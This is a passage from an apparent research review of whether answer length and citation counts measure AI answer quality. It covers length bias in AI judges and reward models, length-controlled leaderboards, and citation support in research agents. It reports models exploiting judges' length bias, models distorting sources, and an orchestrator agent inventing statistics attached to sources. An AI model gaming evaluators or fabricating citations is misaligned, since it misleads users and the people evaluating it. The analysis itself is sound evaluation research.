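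The researchers then made 30 reports 40% longer, either by adding irrelevant text from another field of financial research or by duplicating paragraphs. Neither method produced a detectable gain. This is compatible with the correlation, because the agents' longer reports could contain more analysis, which the padding did not add. A deletion test supports this explanation. When the researchers removed the passages that answered one question on the checklist, the DeepSeek judge's score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 on average. Its scores for questions whose answers used none of the deleted text hardly changed.

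The padding test could also have missed a real effect. If word count alone caused the correlation, 40% more text should add $9.2 \times \ln 1.4 \approx 3.1$ points with the DeepSeek judge and $5.7 \times \ln 1.4 \approx 1.9$ with the GPT judge. The table compares these predictions with the measured gains and their 95% confidence intervals.

| Judge | Predicted gain | Gain from irrelevant text | Gain from duplicated text |
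|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.1 | 1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | 0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.9 | 0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

Of the four intervals, only the one for duplicated text with the DeepSeek judge excludes the prediction. That judge's interval for irrelevant text just includes 3.1, and the GPT judge's smaller prediction is inside both of its intervals. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 30 reports are enough to rule out gains above about 3 points, but not a modest gain from padding.

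They also did not test text that stays on topic but says nothing new, which is a serious gap because that is what a language model is most likely to write when it pads. A judge looking for an oil company's production costs can ignore a passage about an unrelated industry more easily than a paragraph on the general importance of production costs.

The disagreement between the two judges is another reason for caution. DeepSeek gave higher scores overall than the GPT judge, and the gap was larger for agents that wrote longer reports. Across the ten agents, the correlation between average log length and the gap was 0.82. Both judges read the same reports, so differences in content cannot explain the gap. Either DeepSeek gives some credit for length, or the GPT judge misses more of the material in long reports.

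Length could affect which model ranks first. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the longest reports and had the highest completeness score with both judges. When Wang and colleagues compared only reports on the same task whose lengths were within 20% of each other, Claude won 52% of its comparisons, while the runner-up, GLM-5.3, won 60%. Claude stayed in first place when they adjusted for length by regression instead.

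### Length and accuracy

RubricAtlas awards completeness points for including analysis, whether or not the analysis is correct. Long answers do less well in studies that compare length directly with accuracy.

In *ASTRA*, Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues (2026) built a system that diagnoses faults in telecom equipment and tested it on 987 real support tickets. An AI judge compared each report with the engineers' own diagnosis and scored its accuracy from 0 to 5. The shortest fifth of the reports averaged 2.75 and the longest fifth 2.59. This gap is small compared with the standard deviation of individual scores, 0.90, and it doesn't show that extra words caused errors. Difficult faults may lead to both longer reports and worse diagnoses, because the system revises each report until it passes an internal judge's review or has gone through five rounds.

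Following the same tickets through the revisions avoids that problem. In each round, the internal judge pointed out weak or missing parts, and the system gathered more evidence and rewrote the report. Reports grew by 19% over the rounds. For the 674 tickets that went through all of them, the average scores changed as follows:

| Score (0 to 5) | First draft | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.26 | 4.36 |
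| Accuracy | 2.72 | 2.63 |
| Technical depth | 4.36 | 3.83 |

The reports became slightly more complete but no more accurate, and they lost a good deal of technical detail. Javaji and colleagues say the growth came from new evidence, not padding. But they also observe that the model tended to replace error codes and parameter values with general explanations, which are close to padding for an engineer trying to fix a fault. The internal judge had no access to the correct diagnosis and based its requests largely on coverage and grounding, so the revisions improved what it could assess. The final scores also came from a single AI judge, and engineers have not checked them.

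Other studies suggest the opposite. In Lin's study, longer examination answers scored higher than shorter answers to the same question. The judges had an official answer to check them against for 16 of the 24 questions. On the clinical reasoning benchmark described earlier, both models scored higher when asked for more detail.

The kind of question may account for the difference. Many examination questions and clinical scenarios call for several separate points, and a longer answer can include more of them. A fault diagnosis depends mainly on identifying one cause. In 68% of ASTRA's low-accuracy reports, the system blamed a plausible but incorrect component, and further explanation could not correct that error. A report can also become more complete while its diagnosis stays wrong, by including a consistent set of symptom, cause, fix and way to verify the fix.

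### When length carries information

Word count is most useful for spotting answers that are too short, and only if someone knows roughly how much the question requires. A 50-word answer to a question that needs ten separate points has almost certainly left some out, but a 2,000-word answer could still omit some.

Above that minimum, extra length reflects extra content when a model wrote more because it found more relevant material, but it is weak evidence of content when the model has a wordier style or the prompt asked for 3,000 words. Comparing answers by the same model to the same question removes differences in style, but not the effect of a length target.

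When two reports are about the same length, a judge can't use word count to tell which is better. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 160 pairs of research reports whose lengths differed by no more than 10%, excluding web addresses. AI judges used detailed rubrics to determine the better report in each pair, with a check by human reviewers. Without those rubrics, seven general-purpose language models picked the better report in 75% to 92% of pairs, while conventional reward models did so in only 39% to 68%.

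Liu and colleagues also examined 52 cases that the general-purpose models had often misjudged. They attributed only four to a judge mistaking length or tidy structure for depth, and 33 to judging by features unrelated to the rubric. Because they had matched the reports for length, these figures are weak evidence of how often length misleads the same judges when one report is twice as long as the other.

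## How prompts and training lengthen answers, and how evaluators correct for length

The easiest way to get a longer answer is to ask for one. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured how much such a request can change a score. Each model answered the AlpacaEval instructions, which Hu and colleagues also used, in three ways: with no extra request, with "Answer with as much detail as possible", and with a request to be as concise as possible while still giving all necessary information.

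GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the reference model, so its own win rate without an extra request was 50% by definition. That rate fell to 22.9% when it was asked to be concise and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for detail. Such requests could also change how models ranked. Claude 2.1 normally scored 15.7%, just below an older version of GPT-4 (15.8%) and below the open model Mixtral 8x7B (18.3%). When asked for detail, it scored 24.4%, above both models' normal scores.

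Some of this gain may have been deserved, but a leaderboard is supposed to compare models, and anyone could raise a model's ranking on this one by adding a sentence to the prompt. AlpacaEval's designers had not corrected for the judge's preference for longer answers because people showed a similar preference in their data. According to Dubois and colleagues, this became a problem once AlpacaEval was used as a leaderboard, because systems could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

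### Length control

Length control is a statistical adjustment that estimates which answer would win if both were equally long. Dubois and colleagues fitted a formula to the judge's verdicts that predicts the probability of model $m$ beating the reference model $b$ on instruction $x$:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \text{logistic}\left(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\right)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\right)$$

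The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, turns the sum $s$ into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula for reward models. The three terms work as follows:

- The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the reference model.
- The length term depends on $\Delta$, the length of the tested model's answer minus the length of the reference answer. Dividing by the standard deviation shows whether a difference is large for this pair of models. The tanh function flattens large differences, so one standard deviation counts as 0.76, two count as 0.96, and no difference counts as more than 1. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length goes with winning for this model.
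- The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the reference model ($\gamma_x$), and for models differing in how much this affects their chances.

Dubois and colleagues first estimated the difficulty of each instruction from all the models together. They then fitted the other coefficients separately for each model, so that adding a new model to the leaderboard would not change existing scores. Finally, they set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the remaining probabilities over the instructions:

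$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{logistic}(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the instruction's difficulty term is zero, the model term is −0.4 and the length coefficient is 1. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference answer, the length term is 0.76, so the sum is −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36 and the model has a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance falls to 40%.

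The adjustment greatly reduced the effect of the prompts for some models, as these win rates (in percent) for concise and detailed answers show:

| Model | Concise, original | Concise, controlled | Detailed, original | Detailed, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
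| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's range shrank from 41 points to 10, and Mixtral's almost disappeared. Claude 2.1's shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew slightly, although both models' scores varied less relative to their size. So the prompts could still move some models up or down. The remaining differences may partly reflect content, since a concise answer can omit something important even if the judge ignores length.

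Models with short answers gained the most on the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the reference model's, rose 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training lost the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with those models having exploited the judge's length bias.

### Objections to length control

Dubois and colleagues checked their corrected ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between two models' answers. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The gain is encouraging but not conclusive. The p-value for the difference was 0.07, and voters may have a length bias of their own, so agreement with them cannot show that a ranking is free of it.

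The formula also removes the whole effect of length, including any wins that came from better content in a model's longer answers.

Developers could exploit this by making a model cut its answers short whenever it handles an instruction badly. Its losses would then coincide with short answers, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. To prevent this, Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so that the model term explains as much as possible before the length term does.

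That protection can also leave some of the length bias uncorrected. The regression estimates the length coefficient by comparing cases in which the model's answer is relatively long with cases in which it is relatively short. If a model's answers always exceed the reference answers by about the same amount, the length term is almost constant and the regression can't separate it from the model term. Because of the penalty, the regression then attributes more of the effect to the model term, so a consistently wordy model may keep much of the advantage it gained from length.

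*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) questions whether there is a single right length to adjust toward. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on where the reader will see the answer. The paper also considers it unclear whether developers can still game the length-controlled score. It therefore proposes putting a word limit in the prompt.

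For each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions, the researchers set a length limit equal to the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and used that answer as the reference. A model automatically lost if its answer exceeded the limit. Otherwise, an AI judge compared the answer with the reference without seeing the limit. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49.3% of the time, compared with 10.2% for Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 70B had the highest win rate of the standard models, 38.5%, ahead of GPT-4o at 35.7%.

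A strict word limit removes the ambiguity about length, but it makes the score partly a test of obeying the limit. An excellent answer that is one word too long loses to a mediocre one that fits. This is reasonable if the limit comes from the user, but not if the evaluator invented it.

### Style control on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began as a project of the research group LMSYS. Visitors enter a request, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. A Bradley-Terry model then estimates each language model's strength from its wins and losses. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which adds terms to the Bradley-Terry model for answer length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

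For length, the term uses the normalized value of the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their total, $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$. A 20-token difference therefore counts for more between short answers. Before normalization, the value is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalization gives each term a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes when the models are otherwise equal. After correction for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

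The choice of features to correct for affects the result because long answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS corrected for formatting but not length, the coefficient for lists more than tripled to 0.111, presumably because it then included some of the effect of length. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th place to 14th with a correction for length alone, to 8th with one for formatting alone, and to 10th with both.

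LMSYS also warned that its analysis is observational. For example, showing the reasoning behind the answer to a logic problem makes the answer both longer and better, and the regression cannot separate the effects of length and quality on voters' preferences. Randomly varying answer length would test the effect of length more directly, and LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

Arena still publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of its ranking model. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search ranking has left style control off by default since August 2025, when Arena noticed that style affects votes differently in search than in ordinary chat. An answer based on a web search may need room for sources, so a coefficient estimated from ordinary chat might not suit it.

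The same technique can correct for other influences on votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends it to emojis and emotional tone. In May 2026 Arena added terms for two biases in a new kind of comparison that starts mid-conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company that had supplied the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes style control for a competing leaderboard.

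Each correction covers only features that someone has thought to measure. Arena lets companies test unreleased models under code names, and says they generally try many variations to find the best one. If a company chooses among ten variants by their votes, this is a form of best-of-$n$ selection, and the winner may lead because of a stylistic habit that the regression doesn't include. Since September 2025, Arena has reduced one risk of such testing by marking a newly released model's score as preliminary until it receives enough new votes.

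### Training that rewards length

Preference training can make a model wordy by default, even without a prompt that encourages long answers. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied how much of the apparent benefit of this training came from length. They started with versions of Llama 7B, a small model even then, that had already been trained on example answers. They trained reward models on three preference datasets, then used reinforcement learning to make Llama's answers score higher with those reward models.

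Answers became longer with all three collections, even though their subjects and sources of preferences differed. WebGPT has general questions with human judgments, Stack has technical questions with preferences based on users' upvotes, and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length, with each group spanning 20 tokens, and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose that short answers receive a reward of 0 and long ones a reward of 1, both before and after training. If training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%, the average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Rewards within each group haven't changed, so length accounts for the whole increase.

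They also ran a second experiment in which they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest when answer $y$ has the target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. AI judges compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model on 500 test prompts per collection, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

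| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| After training with the reward model | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| After training on length alone | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate for the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

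On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from longer answers. That figure is less reliable because the lengths before and after training barely overlapped, leaving few comparable answers. A second run with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model had more overlap, and 15.1% of its smaller gain came from something other than length. The share from something other than length was higher on Stack, which may partly be because its answers were already near the maximum length.

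Training on length alone worked about as well as training with a reward model built from thousands of preferences, even though the length formula ignored the question. This doesn't show that the judges simply preferred more words, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer answers than length-only training on WebGPT and RLCD, yet hardly improved on chance. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetition and pushed the model toward more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell to 53% and 51%.

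The researchers acknowledge that the judges might also have had a length bias. Human judges would not necessarily have solved this problem. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* cites earlier work suggesting that longer answers are more likely to contain inaccuracies, which people can miss on difficult tasks. Training on human approval can then make answers more persuasive without making them more correct.

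Singhal and colleagues tried to stop training from lengthening answers by penalizing long answers, excluding them from training and changing how the reward was calculated. These measures often kept answers shorter than ordinary training did, but answers still became longer than they were before training, and no measure worked on every dataset. Excluding or penalizing long answers often stopped the model from learning to raise its reward at all.

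The reward models were the main source of the problem. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. Balancing the training data so that long and short answers won equally often changed it to −0.13, but accuracy at predicting human preferences fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The reward model had apparently learned little from those preferences besides length. Another change to the training reduced the correlation to 0.35 without lowering accuracy, which was 62.5%.

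### Reward models that overcorrect

Developers of newer reward models have selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that this can create a bias against them. They tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where an explanation can be lengthened without changing the answer.

For each problem, a language model wrote a correct solution, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct solution to about 477 words. A reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is concise or verbose. The table gives the percentage of problems on which each reward model preferred the correct solution, and the last column shows the effect of the repair described below.

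| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

When the solutions were about equally long (first column), DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones, so its 83.7% probably came from choosing the longer text. The newer models could distinguish them but often rejected a correct solution when it was verbose, and AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 25 percentage points this way.

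Fein and colleagues object that extra words can make a model pick a wrong answer over a right one. They don't object to a model picking a short correct solution over a long correct one, which is reasonable if concision counts as a merit. Some of the drop could still be legitimate if the expansions muddled some steps, as can easily happen when a small language model rewrites a proof or calculation at three times the length.

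The repair changes the numbers a reward model uses internally without retraining it. When the model reads an answer, it turns the text into a long list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$, from which it calculates the reward. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for verbose correct solutions and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every new list:

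$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}$$

If the list had only two numbers, (3, 2), and the first represented verbosity, the repaired list would be (0, 2). The rest of the calculation proceeds as usual. The same procedure works whether a model scores longer answers higher or lower, and nobody has to specify how length affects the reward.

The repair nearly closed the gap for most of the newer models and returned DeBERTa to roughly chance, which reflects its actual ability on these problems. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The answers that users would see improved only modestly. When the reward models chose among 64 solutions to each problem in a new math set, the share of correct choices rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

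The broader test also shows why the correlation between length and reward is a poor way to detect overcorrection. AllenAI-Llama-8B rejected many verbose math solutions, yet on RewardBench 2 it tended to give longer answers higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.37. After the repair, the correlation rose to 0.44. Longer answers in that collection may often be better, so a developer who aimed for a correlation of 0 could have worsened the model's bias against verbose answers.

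Correcting for length can also allow another bias to grow. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, penalized length during reinforcement learning and got shorter answers, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. This is possibly because reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. In Fein and colleagues' tests, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points when the correct answer included an expression of uncertainty. If a model has to shorten its answers, phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" may be among those it can remove with the least loss of reward.

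Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers may not reveal whether the correction worked. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can give identical results on such a set, including accuracy and win rates, even when the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training leads the language model to write answers that differ from those in the test set, so developers need to check the trained model's own answers for accuracy and confidence as well as length.

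### When brevity becomes the target

Asking a model to be brief often reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), adding "Please write as concisely as possible" raised the average conciseness score from 44.8 to 57.2 and lowered correctness by 1.7 percentage points. The loss was similar for GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini. The latter two reason before they reply, so the instruction may have shortened their answers without shortening their reasoning, and some of the loss may have come from information left out of the answers. The paper describes this as a favorable trade, which is fair for casual questions but less clearly so for medical or legal ones.

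The loss can be even smaller when the task has one short answer. *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the instruction "Be Concise" on grade-school math with five small models. On average, the models used 88.5% as many tokens as usual and kept 99.9% of their accuracy, though the paper describes prompts of this kind as inconsistent. The 12% cut is also mild and may have removed only repetition and pleasantries.

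Models differ in how closely they follow the same request, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that the same instruction to be brief shortened large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but small models' answers by only 15%. If accuracy changes more for the large models, they may be more sensitive to brevity, or they may just have followed the instruction more closely.

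Training a model to be brief can do much more damage than prompting it to be brief. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained small language models to give shorter clinical answers, using a setting $\lambda$ that controls how strongly training favors conciseness. It measured accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions, where longer answers can't earn extra credit.

| Pressure to be concise ($\lambda$) | Accuracy |
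|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 44.0% |
| 0.50 | 31.9% |
| 1.00 | 4.6% |

The 3.2-point improvement at 0.25 is not strong evidence that brevity helped, because with 1,000 questions each percentage has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The later declines are far too large to be due to chance. At the highest setting, most responses were only one or two tokens long, and accuracy was well below that of random guessing among four options, presumably because many responses contained no usable choice.

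Average length changed little across the three settings, so a developer who monitored only length could have missed the collapse. The five-point model of claims and quality applies here in reverse. Removing padding does no harm, but continued pressure removes the points the reader needs. DRBench Pro's shortened research reports are a milder example.

One alternative is to make the desired length depend on the question. The Claude 3 system prompt, quoted in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, called for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough answers to complex or open-ended ones. According to the paper, there was no known systematic evaluation of such prompts in 2024. These prompts also leave the model to judge how much a question requires, so a model that misses a complication will answer too briefly.

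## Citation count and whether the sources support the claims

A citation counts toward the total whether or not it is any use. It can also fail in more ways than a word can, because its value depends on a second document that most readers never open. A citation count leaves at least six questions unanswered:

- Does the source exist? A model may give a web address that never led anywhere.
- Does the link work? A real page may have moved or gone offline.
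- Is the source on the topic? A claim about ibuprofen may link to a page about paracetamol.
- Does it support the claim? A page about ibuprofen may not contain the figure that the answer takes from it.
- Is it a suitable source? A supplement seller's blog may contain the figure, but a patient needs better evidence.
- Do the claims that need sources have them? An answer can cite three trivial facts correctly and give no source for its main recommendation.

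A page that doesn't exist cannot support a claim, and a page on another topic rarely does. A page can fully support a claim and still be an unsuitable source. Checking citations one by one also cannot show whether an answer leaves an important claim uncited.

### Accuracy and thoroughness

Citation accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the claim they accompany. Citation thoroughness is the share of all the correct claim-source links available that the answer actually gives. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, calculate both from two tables, each with a row for every statement in the answer and a column for every source it lists. In the citation matrix $C$, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source and 0 if it doesn't. In the support matrix $F$, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it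 there. A language model fills in $F$ by comparing the statements with the text of the sources. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} \qquad \text{thoroughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} F_{ij}}$$

Their worked example is an answer with seven statements, five sources and these seven citations:

| Statement | Source cited | Does the source support it? |
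|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |

Four of the seven citations are correct, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support matrix contains ten links, some of which are missing from the answer (source 4 also supports statement 1, for example), so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

An answer can score low on thoroughness because it sensibly cites only one source per claim. In the example, six statements are relevant to the question, and five have support in at least one source. An answer that gave each of those five a single correct citation would have an accuracy of 100% but a thoroughness of only 50%. Most of the missing citations would be second sources for claims that already had one.

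Neither measure detects claims that have no support. A claim without a citation does not lower accuracy, and a claim that no listed source supports adds nothing to the denominator of thoroughness. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues therefore report the share of unsupported statements separately. When they tested public systems on 303 questions in August 2025, You.com's research mode scored 72.3% for accuracy and 83.5% for thoroughness, yet 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support in any source it listed. It listed 57 sources on average, more than the other research systems, and left two-thirds of them uncited. The exact figures deserve some caution because the language model's judgments of support correlated only 0.62 with those of human annotators.

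### Counting only supported citations

An evaluator can try to improve the citation count by counting only supported citations. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this with the "effective citations" score described earlier, the average number of supported citations per task. It also reports citation accuracy, which is calculated for each report and then averaged over the benchmark's 100 tasks. A report without any citations gets an accuracy of 0. The table shows four of the 16 systems tested in spring 2025, with the benchmark's overall score for report quality.

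| System | Effective citations | Citation accuracy | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 111.2 | 81.4% | 48.9 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 40.8 | 78.0% | 47.0 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 31.3 | 90.2% | 42.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 9.8 | 94.0% | 28.5 |

Ranking by accuracy alone would put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first, although it had the lowest quality score of all 16 systems. Counting supported citations is useful because it gives credit for finding more evidence. But the quality scores are not neutral evidence for using this count, because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced both the scores and the reference reports.

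The count also doesn't subtract unsupported citations. Gemini's figures imply about 25 of these in an average report, and Perplexity's about 3. A system that adds ten citations, only one of them supported, gains a point on the count, and the other nine affect only the separate accuracy score. The benchmark merges duplicates only when they cite the same page, so a report that cites three pages for one fact can earn three points.

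### How often citations fail

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, on subjects from medicine to personal finance, to ten models that search the web. The prompt did not ask for a particular number of citations. A language model then compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. In 30.6% of them, the answer distorted its source, usually by stating something that the page did not contain. In 27.1%, the type of source was unsuited to the subject, as when an answer cited a personal blog for a medical question. In 5.1%, the source's purpose conflicted with the question, as when an answer cited a promotional page for a factual query.

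A model can do well on one of these checks and badly on another. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources 8.0% of the time but distorted its sources 42.3% of the time. For Claude Haiku, the rates were 30.1% and 12.3%. Across all the citations, 0.42% failed all three checks, which is the rate expected if the failures are independent.

Even a modest failure rate per citation affects many answers. Claude Sonnet distorted the source in 13.1% of its citations, but with almost 13 citations per answer, 62.9% of its answers had at least one distortion. The rate per citation matters more to someone who relies on a single claim, while the rate per answer matters more to someone who copies the whole answer into a report.

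These rates leave out many citations because the researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages. Forums often blocked their program, so the true share of unsuitable sources is probably higher. But the suitability score depends on the kind of publisher, so an excellent blog by a medical specialist would fail. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was a small and already old model, although it agreed well with human annotators on samples of 200 items per task.

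#### Dead and nonexistent links

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) distinguished links that had stopped working from links that probably never worked. Their program requested each cited address and, if the request failed, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. A saved copy meant that the page had once existed. If there was none, they classified the address as invented.

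Across ten systems answering the DeepResearch Bench tasks, 5% to 18% of links failed and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. The archive may have missed some real pages, so the second range may be too high. The reports came from an existing collection, so some of the failed links may have worked when the systems cited them.

Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rates, with 18.5% of links failing and 13.3% apparently invented. OpenAI's research agent had 10.1% and 3.5%, so most of its failed links had once led to real pages. Rao and colleagues report that research agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for simpler search-using models. But Gemini supplied nearly three-quarters of the research agents' links, and OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than the simpler models' average, so the difference may be due to Gemini rather than to research agents in general.

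This kind of failure is easy to reduce. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their answers, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, mostly because sites blocked it or required payment. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. A working link does not show that the source supports the claim. A model could pass this check by replacing a dead link with any live page, so developers who train models to pass it would also need to test support.

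#### Where research agents lose the evidence

Research systems sometimes omit citations where they are needed. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested three leading open-source systems on 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. They measured citation recall, the share of sentences needing a citation that have citations supporting them. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

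In such systems, several agents (language models with assigned jobs) pass information along a chain. Some search and summarize pages, others turn the summaries into notes, and an "orchestrator" assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's output with its own input and sorted the mistakes into four types:

- The input does not support the statement.
- The statement relies on input that had no citation.
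- The input had a citation, but the agent dropped it.
- The agent kept some of the necessary citations but not all of them.

They then traced the faulty sentences in the final reports back to the agent responsible. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors started with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. Adding the right citation would improve the report in those cases, and a higher citation count would reflect that improvement. In TrajectoryKit, unsupported statements made up 95% of the errors, and the orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still had quality scores close to MS-Agent's.

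The tracing method may attribute too large a share of the mistakes to the orchestrator. It starts with the agent that wrote the final text and stops at the first mistake it finds, so if a note was wrong and the orchestrator also mishandled it, only the orchestrator's mistake is counted. This could matter a good deal in AI-Q, where the note-writing agents made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 30.9%.

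Two small changes to AI-Q each raised citation recall from 64.5% to just under 70% on a larger set of 50 tasks. One replaced the notes with extracts from the sources, and the other told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The gains of about 5 points are promising but uncertain, because the standard errors were 3 to 4 points. Citation precision also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction, so the higher recall did not come from adding citations indiscriminately.

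### Support across 14 models

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested whether each citation's link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. They gave 14 models a web search tool and research questions from two benchmarks, DeepResearch Bench and BrowseComp. A program extracted the citations from each report and retrieved the pages, and a language model judged relevance and support. "Cited reports" in the table is the share of questions for which the tested model produced a report with valid citations.

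| Model | Cited reports | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
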